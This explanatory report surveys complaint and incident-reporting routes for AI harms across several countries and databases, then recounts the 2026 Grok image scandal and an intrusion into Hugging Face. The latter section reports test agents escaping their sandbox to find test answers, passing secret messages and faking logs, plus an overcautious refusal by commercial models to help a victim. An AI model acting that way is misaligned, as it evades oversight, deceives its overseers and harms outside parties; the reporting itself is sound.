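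Ofcom refused to say which platforms the complaints concerned or what people had written. The Communications Act 2003 bars it from disclosing information about a business that it obtained through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or another exception applies. British reporters therefore have only the total number of complaints, whereas reporters could read the complaints about ChatGPT that Americans had sent to the FTC.

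### Which chatbots does the Online Safety Act cover?

The act covers services that let users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the act if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
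2. It doesn't search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
3. It can't generate pornographic content.

The talking toy probably meets all three. The brother's chatbot may not, since many general-purpose chatbots now search the web. But that would hardly help his sister, because for adults the act mainly covers illegal content, and telling a man to stop taking his medication is dangerous but not obviously illegal.

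The UK government has accepted that its rules cover chatbots unevenly. Two chatbots that pose a similar risk can face different rules because only one of them searches the internet. Ofcom ran into this problem when it investigated X over images made by Grok but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. On December 8, 2026, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on how to use that power. The consultation runs until January 26, 2027. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says that regulations should reach Parliament in 2027. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content, and Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of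 qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The change would matter most for chatbots that encourage suicide or produce child sexual abuse material. Hanson and Levitt (2026) write in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the power extends to the use of AI to commit or facilitate the serious crimes that the act calls priority offences. This could also help the researcher. If the flaw made four companies' models explain how to commit one of those crimes, Ofcom could ask what each company had done to prevent it. The brother's conversations would probably still fall outside the rules.

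### How a super-complaint works

Since January 2026, organizations have been able to bring Ofcom a super-complaint, which is a formal complaint about a risk to many people. Unlike an ordinary complaint, it gets a reply. According to Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026), the organization must represent users or the public, be independent of the services Ofcom regulates, contribute regularly as an expert to public debate about online safety, and be likely to follow Ofcom's guidance. Individuals can't bring a super-complaint, but they can take their evidence to an eligible organization.

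Suppose a children's charity has collected 40 families' accounts of a companion chatbot that encourages self-harm. It would go through these steps:

1. The charity names the service and describes the feature or conduct that creates a material risk of significant harm. It attaches evidence that Ofcom can verify.
2. Because the complaint is about a single service, the charity also explains why it is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people.
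3. Ofcom decides within 30 days whether the charity is eligible.
4. If the complaint also meets the other requirements, Ofcom usually responds within 90 days, unless it needs more information.

The reply can be a decision to do nothing, but that is more than the FTC has to give an advocacy group that asks for an investigation. The main drawback is that a super-complaint has to concern services regulated under the Online Safety Act. If the companion chatbot meets all three conditions for being outside the act, the charity can't use this route.

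Ofcom's *Super-complaints received since January 2026* (2026), a response to a freedom of information request, confirmed on July 16 that the regulator had received no super-complaints on any subject. It is too early to call the process a failure, because it was only six months old and evidence of this quality takes time to gather.

An older kind of super-complaint may suit chatbots better, because it applies whether or not the product searches the web. Since 2003, government-designated consumer groups, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, have been able to complain about features of a market that significantly harm consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority must publish a response within 90 days.

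### Australia can act on one person's report

Australia's eSafety Commissioner runs four complaint schemes under the Online Safety Act 2021. They cover:

- cyberbullying of children;
- serious online abuse of adults;
- intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes;
- illegal and restricted material, such as child sexual abuse or pro-terror content.

The commissioner can investigate after a single complaint and order a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted the material to remove it, usually within 24 hours. For cyberbullying and adult abuse, the victim generally has to complain to the platform first and wait 48 hours. Victims of intimate-image abuse can complain directly to the commissioner. The commissioner doesn't have to order a removal, but can take someone who ignores an order to court. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500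 for posting deepfake intimate images of Australian women.

This system works well when there is something to take down, but the sister's problem is a private conversation, so a removal order would achieve nothing. The commissioner also enforces industry codes, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Since March 2026, these codes have required companies to keep AI companion chatbots from having sexual or self-harm conversations with children. They don't protect the brother, because he is an adult.

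The father would do better to report to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which takes reports of unsafe products but doesn't promise to resolve each one. A supplier must notify the government within two days of learning that a product may have caused a death or a serious injury or illness, but that rule wouldn't apply here because his daughter wasn't hurt.

### Hotlines in China

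China has several national hotlines, and three of them could receive a report about AI:

- *12377* takes reports of illegal and harmful online information for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator.
- *12315* takes consumer complaints for the market regulator.
- *12387* takes reports of cybersecurity incidents.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI give users an explicit right to report a service that breaks the law. They also require companies to run complaint channels and publish how long they take to answer. The rules don't set a deadline for the government's reply.

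The consumer hotline has firmer procedures. Under the market regulator's 2019 rules, a local office had seven working days to tell a consumer whether it would accept a complaint. It could then try to mediate, which might get the brother a refund for a subscription but wouldn't make the chatbot safer. To address the safety problem, his sister could file a report alleging that the company had broken the law. The office normally had 15 working days to decide whether to open a case, and had to tell her the decision if she gave her real name.

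The internet hotline is harder to assess. Chinese authorities have counted more than ten million reports in one month across official channels and platforms, and the same system takes reports of fraud, pornography and banned political speech. A warning about a chatbot's medical advice could easily be overlooked. Publicly criticizing a well-connected company or a government policy also carries risks in China that it doesn't in Australia.

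The 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents mainly bind organizations that run networks. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most others have four. The logistics company would have to report the break-in if it was serious enough, for example if it exposed the personal data of more than a million people. The rules also encourage the public to report serious incidents. Bad advice from a chatbot would rarely qualify, because it doesn't damage a network or its data.

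In April 2026, China issued separate rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. A draft from December 2025 addressed the sister's problem more directly than most laws elsewhere. It would have required companies to detect emotional dependence and to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. It also called for complaint channels, but the companies would run them. Under such rules, an outsider can allege a specific violation, which the sister cannot do in Britain.

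### What South Korea's AI Basic Act gives a complainant

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It lets the Ministry of Science and ICT demand documents from a company or send inspectors after someone reports a violation of certain duties. These duties include labeling AI-generated content, managing the risks of the largest models, and protecting people from "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it.

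So an outsider's report can start an investigation, but the ministry doesn't have to open one. The sister would also have to connect her brother's case to one of those duties, and a general-purpose chatbot may not count as high-impact AI. The ministry has promised not to fine companies for at least a year, and said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is a trivial amount for a large AI company.

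She would still get an answer, because the Civil Petitions Treatment Act requires Korean agencies to handle petitions and tell petitioners the result, usually within a week or two. People can file through the online portal e-People, which sends each petition to the responsible agency. The reply may only explain politely why the ministry won't act, but few other countries guarantee a reply.

Researchers disagree about whether Korean AI developers must report incidents. Wei and Heim counted South Korea among the jurisdictions with mandatory reporting. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found no channel for reporting serious incidents in the act or its enforcement decree. They may disagree because they define reporting differently. Developers of the largest models must have a system for monitoring and responding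 to safety incidents and tell the ministry how they have done so, but that isn't the same as notifying it of each incident. Schwab and colleagues noted that the government was consulting on a draft that might partly close the gap.

### India and Canada

In India, a person who is unhappy with how an online intermediary, such as a social media company, handled a complaint can appeal to the government through a Grievance Appellate Committee. The committee aims to decide within 30 days, and the platform must comply with its decision. A victim of an AI-generated fake on social media could use this process. It is less clear whether the process covers chatbots, because a company that generates the answers itself may not be an intermediary.

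Canada's federal privacy law requires the Privacy Commissioner to investigate complaints, with some exceptions, and to report on each one within a year. In April 2023 the commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI after a complaint that ChatGPT used personal information without consent. This is one of the clearest examples of a public complaint leading to an investigation of a major AI company. But the investigation was still running two years later, and the commissioner can only recommend changes. After receiving the commissioner's report, the complainant can take the case to the Federal Court.

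### Two comparisons of incident reporting

Schwab and colleagues looked for laws and policies in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that don't host a developer of frontier models. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, they read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and asked outside experts to check for omissions. They recorded a gap only after a complete search found nothing. They left out the United States, China, and military and national-security uses.

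Eight of the twenty impose no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the reporting duties set by EU law.

Many existing duties are incomplete. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty needs an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions they found, 19 state no consequence, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are EU rules, and the third covers generative AI used by Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty in force requiring providers of AI models or systems to report serious incidents.

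The study counts duties to report, so residents of a country with a zero may still have somewhere to complain. Canada has a zero, for example, but its Privacy Commissioner must investigate most complaints. The most relevant finding for the researcher is that no body in the sample is responsible for combining reports about different companies' models. If the same failure appears in four companies' models, each report stays with that company's regulator, and nobody is required to check for a pattern.

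The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, published a broader assessment in November. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries, including the United States and China, and uses public information up to August 31. It rates each country on 22 indicators, from S at the top down to D. For incident reporting, the researchers asked whether a country has:

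1. an official channel for reporting AI incidents;
2. a legal duty to report them;
3. rules that explicitly cover near misses;
4. formal arrangements for sharing incident information with other institutions or the public;
5. published records of specific incidents that officials received or handled;
6. an official response to incidents listed in public databases.

A country needs the first, second and fifth for an A. An S also requires information sharing and either coverage of near misses or an official response to incidents in the databases. Only about a quarter of the countries got an A or an S, compared with about two-thirds for monitoring AI risks, so governments seem better at watching for problems in general than at receiving reports of particular ones.

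This method probably makes some countries look worse than they are. The World Internet Conference counted only channels that specifically address or mention AI and excluded general data-protection rules, so the ICO's duty to answer complaints wouldn't improve Britain's rating. The researchers also recorded a "no" whenever they found no public evidence, which penalizes governments that publish little. But a country can get an A for a channel that only companies may use. A separate question covers complaint channels for AI, but its answer is combined into a wider rating that also includes public consultations and AI literacy programs.

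## What happens to a report sent to an AI incident database?

People in a country with no official channel for AI reports can still report to an incident database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a US nonprofit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Only the first takes submissions from the public, and neither can compel a company to do anything.

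### Submitting to the AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, lets anyone submit a case, including anonymously. On its website, it tells people to submit an event even if they aren't sure it qualifies.

The form asks for the web address, title, author and publication date of a source, but the woman worried about her brother has only private conversations. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records "publicly documented allegations". Editors will accept a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. So she would have to write publicly about her brother's illness or persuade a journalist to do so.

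Once a source arrives, the editors handle it in roughly this way:

1. They check whether the database already covers the event. If it does, they attach the new source to the existing entry.
2. If it doesn't, they ask whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate.
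3. If every answer is yes, they write a short, neutral entry that names the alleged developer and uses words such as "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute.
4. If the source describes a danger but no event, they can file it as an "issue" instead.

The editors judge whether a source supports the entry, but they don't investigate whether every claim in it is true.

The researcher's flaw would be an issue, because nobody has used it to cause harm. The father's report is harder to classify. A wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue too, but an event counts as a near miss if someone outside the system interrupts a chain of events that could readily have led to harm. The father took the toy away before his daughter tried to light a match, so his report might qualify as a near miss. One of the guide's examples of a near miss is a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker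 cuts the power, which is almost exactly the forklift case that California's law leaves out. The night manager could get that case into the database if there were a public source for it.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions and listed 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Daniel Atherton, its lead editor, had supplied more than half of the submissions, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what he happens to read. But the editors also use reports from strangers. Anonymous contributors had sent 934 submissions and are credited with 156 new incidents.

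A published entry may never reach the company concerned. Longpre and colleagues found no process at the database for sharing reports with developers or governments.

### How the OECD's monitor finds its entries

The OECD's monitor works almost entirely from news articles, which AI models sort. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the summary. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, at most a few dozen end up in the monitor.

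The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. Its monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event will probably appear as a separate entry. These duplicates inflate the monitor's totals, which were 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026.

The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, based on the reporting framework by Perset and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was not yet a public form. Until it is, outsiders can get an incident into the monitor only through news coverage.

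### Which events reach a database?

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass. They expect a fatal self-driving crash to get through and a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes, in a country where English isn't the main language, to disappear. The two cases might go like this:

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
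| Detection: someone can notice the harm | Witnesses see it immediately | Each applicant sees only their own rejection |
| Attribution: someone recognizes AI's role | The car has no driver | Applicants don't know that a model scored them |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Police and the company both have records | The lender replaces the system and deletes the scores |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates and journalists ask questions | Nobody can afford to sue, and the lender stays silent |
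| Capture: the database picks up the report | English-language articles appear within hours | There is no article to find |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | A specific event killed someone | Even a study of the pattern might count only as an issue |

The effects of the six filters multiply. Suppose each one lets through 90% of crashes but only half of unfair credit decisions. About 53% of the crashes would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the credit decisions. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 34 crashes for every unfair credit decision, and a reader might conclude that credit scoring was hardly a problem.

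### Why more entries don't necessarily mean more danger

The number of entries can rise because a system causes harm in a larger share of uses, because more people use it, or because people become more likely to report the harm.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate them for conversations in which Americans sought help from chatbots with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But their estimates, based largely on figures that OpenAI had published, were very different:

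- Relevant conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million.
- Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million.
- The harmful share therefore fell from about 60% to 33%.

So the total harm grew while the rate of harm per conversation fell, but the number of entries would not have shown the size of the growth or the fall in the rate. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while the rate of harm fell, and about a 10% probability that both had risen. The remaining probability was inconclusive.

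The OECD's monitor had 77 matching US entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report collisions to the state, which gives researchers a rare official record to check a database against. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2014 to 2025. Incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days, so the most recent months tend to look safer than they were. The researchers concluded that statistical models couldn't determine the risk from such data alone, and that panels of experts should interpret it. Sean McGregor, the database's executive director, co-wrote both this study and the one on chatbots.

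The OECD has been less careful at times. Its *AI Incidents* refers to an "exponential increase in AI incidents", although it also says that incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the total. Greater use of AI and more press coverage could explain much of that increase. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* takes a safer approach by studying how each topic's share of coverage changes.

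### Have officials acted on database entries?

The clearest official uses draw on the databases' methods and overall trends rather than individual entries. The Netherlands uses the OECD's reporting framework to share information within government, according to Longpre and colleagues. The OECD analyzes the entries in its incident monitor to advise policymakers. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI mentioned public incident databases but noted that their operators decide case by case what to track. None of these examples shows that an entry changed a decision by a regulator, legislature or court.

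It would be hard to prove that a database entry had prompted officials to act. Most entries summarize news stories that officials can read for themselves, as Florida's lawyers evidently did before suing OpenAI. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to prefer regulators' notices and court filings as sources, and an entry written after a regulator has investigated a crash can't have prompted that investigation.

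A database may have more influence on the press. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran a story whose headline attributed the finding to a "study". This worried them because the headline gave an informal post the authority of research.

### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

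Someone who has found a flaw usually wants the developers to fix it, and a public entry is a slow way to get that done. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues released on July 1, 2026, is meant to send one report to everyone who needs it. It grew out of Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which proposed standard reports and a center to distribute them.

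The team first audited 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations, incident databases and others. It found five recurring problems:

1. *People can't find the right channel or tell how it works.* Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports.
2. *The scope is unclear.* Some systems take only security weaknesses and others only incidents, and their categories don't match.
3. *The forms ask for different things.* One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI systems, has 53.
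4. *Reports don't travel.* There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
5. *Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.* The AI Incident Database was the only one of the 12 with instructions for child sexual abuse material.

In the summer of 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CISA. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had found. They wanted it to be short, while the people who would receive the reports wanted more detail. The team compromised on a form with six required fields and up to 30 in all, which shows people only the questions relevant to their case.

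The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the user to the right authorities. Otherwise it produces a file that both people and computers can read, and suggests developers, security coordinators and databases that should receive it. The user chooses among them or downloads the file.

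*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the tool at launch as a demo that delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For other organizations, it gave the sender a list of recipients and a file to download. One confirmed recipient is CERT/CC, which will put these reports through its usual disclosure process, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

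CERT/CC is part of the university, not the government. FLARE-AI's reports are also designed to work with CISA's systems, but no government agency appears to have confirmed that it receives them. The tool doesn't prepare complaints for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so filling in the form doesn't start the legal deadlines those regulators must meet.

Official backing would help reporting schemes. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, warned that they need credible and authoritative organizations behind them (Knight, 2026, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). A bill introduced in the House in June would have NIST maintain a central database of flaws.

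With FLARE-AI, the researcher can already write one report for CERT/CC and all four companies, even if some copies have to go by e-mail. But the tool may also preselect public incident databases as recipients, and the researcher should deselect those until the companies have fixed the flaw.

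## How did governments respond to two prominent AI incidents of 2026?

Two incidents in 2026 involved many of these bodies. In January, governments on several continents acted against Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualized images of real women and children. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to a test. Governments responded to the Grok incident within days, while the first known subpoena over the Hugging Face intrusion took more than a month.

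| | Hugging Face intrusion | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of harm | July 11–13: the agents break in | Late December 2025: users post sexualized edits of strangers' photos |
| First public report | July 16: Hugging Face publishes a disclosure | Within days: victims post about it and news stories follow |
| First official contact | By July 16: Hugging Face tells law enforcement | January 2: French politicians report the images to Paris prosecutors |
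| First compulsory step | August 24: Alabama announces a subpoena | January 2: India orders X to remove unlawful images |
| Outcome so far | California has sued, but no court has ruled on its claims | X restricted the tool in January, and the EU later banned such systems |

### Who discovered the Hugging Face intrusion?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the break-in through its own monitoring, had told law enforcement, and still didn't know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the logistics company with the stolen files.

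But Hugging Face had far more expertise than most victims. Its staff used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The staff then switched to a model they could run themselves, which few logistics companies could do.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible and that its own security team had discovered the activity. Reuters' sources, however, said OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been told, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* reports that OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

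OpenAI's later technical report largely reconciles the two accounts. An internal alert did start OpenAI's investigation, but not until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, when they found some of Hugging Face's credentials and contacted the company. So the two companies established the link by comparing evidence, without needing a government body.

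OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to respond. On May 26, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, staff investigated an alert about the same kind of test and decided it could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline and fixed the weakness it had found, then resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response, without conceding that anyone expected the agents to attack another company.

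OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on July 20. It did not comment to KQED, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that a spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. In KQED's account, the spokesperson didn't name them. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

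### Did OpenAI have to report it to California?

Cal OES decided that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said so at a legislative hearing on August 10, according to Mission Local. There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report anyway.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break this category into three questions:

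1. *Did the models use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?* Perhaps. They evaded restrictions, but in July it wasn't known whether they had tried to hide it.
2. *Did this happen outside a test designed to produce such behavior?* Arguably yes. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and hadn't set out to see whether they would deceive it.
3. *Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?* This is the hardest to show, because the damage was limited and fell far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe.

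KQED was firmer, writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that, so Arnold and Llerena's reading is better.

The answer to the first question also became clearer after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a review of the agents' behavior. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. An agent that falsifies its logs is deceiving whoever relies on them. The question about catastrophic risk remains open, but SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The argument for reporting was therefore stronger in September than when Snow spoke.

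A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the statement doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable.

The public probably lost little information as a result, because OpenAI published an account one day after making the connection, while the state would have given it 15 days to file a short, confidential report. But California lost some leverage. If the incident had clearly been reportable, the state could have penalized OpenAI for failing to report it, and other developers would have known they had to report similar ones. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

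State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Letters, then subpoenas

The first official responses in Washington had no legal force. The White House was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and wrote that the company had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. As the minority, they couldn't issue a subpoena on their own.

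Fifteen Republican state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, acted next. By August 4, they had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter can't force a company to answer questions, but it makes deleting materials risky, because a judge in a later lawsuit can punish a company for destroying evidence it had been told to keep.

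Some of the states' public statements went beyond the known facts. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the model was a research prototype it never intended to release.

Alabama took the first publicly known compulsory step. On August 24 its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena about OpenAI's oversight and safeguards. Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a "massive" data breach in the rest of its title, but Hugging Face had reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

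California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

### What California alleges and how OpenAI replied

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim that Florida also made. The main allegations, none of which a court has yet ruled on, are these:

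- *Unsafe practices.* OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.
- *Deception.* OpenAI told the public that it had strong safeguards while breaking its own policies.
- *A pattern of incidents.* OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as reported by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.
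- *Obstruction.* OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

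OpenAI's own dates partly support the claim that the break-in was foreseeable, because staff had dealt with misbehaving agents in the same kind of test two weeks earlier. OpenAI can answer that it fixed the weakness it knew about and the agents then found another. The figure of 80 incidents is harder to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, since some may have been trivial.

The independent report doesn't settle the claim of obstruction. Mission Local found that OpenAI had limited the reviewers to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, and that the reviewers had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it investigated and responded. California needs answers to those questions to prove that OpenAI was careless. However, companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires them to hand over, and a judge may find that OpenAI was entitled to withhold some of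 the material.

California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices and repay people who lost money, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the judge instead counted each person OpenAI allegedly misled. Either way, an order to change how the company tests its models would matter more than the penalties.

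### Arizona's criminal investigation

On November 18, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said the state had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Faces Investigation in Arizona Over Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The investigation concerns the "apparent infiltration of banks" by AI agents, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026), rather than the break-in at Hugging Face.

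Little else is public. A Chinese summary of the Reuters report, IT之家's *因智能体入侵银行系统，美国亚利桑那州对OpenAI等人工智能企业展开刑事调查* (2026), says that Mayes declined to name the banks or the other companies, that charges may never follow, and that OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment. It is also unclear who alerted her office. If a bank or one of its customers did, this would be the best example so far of an outsider's report leading to a criminal investigation of an AI developer.

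A conviction would be difficult if nobody told the agents to enter a bank's systems. The same summary reports that Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab had already started blocking outside AI agents from online banking the month before.

### How the Grok images came to light

The evidence against Grok was much easier to see. In late December 2025, X, the social network that xAI owned, made it easy for users to have Grok edit photos other people had posted. They asked it to put women, and in some cases children, into bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, where anyone, including the victims, could see them.

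Women told reporters that they had complained to X and that new images kept appearing. The removal rules in the US Take It Down Act didn't yet apply.

AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined about 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Genevieve Oh, a social media researcher, estimated that Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in early January. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported finding sexual images of girls aged about 11 to 13 that users of a dark-web forum said they had made with Grok.

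Few victims seem to have used official channels. Australia's eSafety Commissioner said that reports about Grok had risen from almost none to several in a couple of weeks. Grok was making thousands of images an hour, so the number of reports was a poor measure of the scale of the problem.

The clearest case of outsiders' reports leading to official action comes from France, though these outsiders were politicians. Ministers and members of parliament reported the images to Paris prosecutors on January 2, and the prosecutors added them to an existing investigation of X. A month later, French police searched X's Paris offices.

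Governments took their first official steps before some of the best-known evidence was published. On January 22, after X had announced its main restrictions, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

### Who acted fastest against Grok?

India, Indonesia and Malaysia took the most forceful steps first, while Ofcom was the quickest of the three Western authorities to open a formal investigation.

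| Authority | First public step | Next step | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | January 5: says it has contacted X urgently, and gives it until January 9 to explain | January 12: opens an investigation | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or asking a court to restrict access |
| European Commission | January 8: orders X to keep documents about Grok | January 26: opens an investigation | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and urgent interim measures |
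| California's attorney general | January 14: announces an investigation | January 16: tells xAI in writing to stop | Suing for a court order and penalties |
| Indonesia | January 10: blocks Grok | February 1: restores access on conditions | Blocking a service immediately |
| Malaysia | Early January: sends notices to X and xAI | January 11: blocks Grok | Blocking a service immediately |

Ofcom opened its investigation seven days after first making contact, which is very fast for a regulator. The Commission opened its case three weeks after Ofcom's first contact, but in the meantime it protected evidence with a binding order to keep documents. Bonta said an "avalanche of reports" prompted his investigation. He may have meant news reports, since he invited victims to file complaints in the same announcement.

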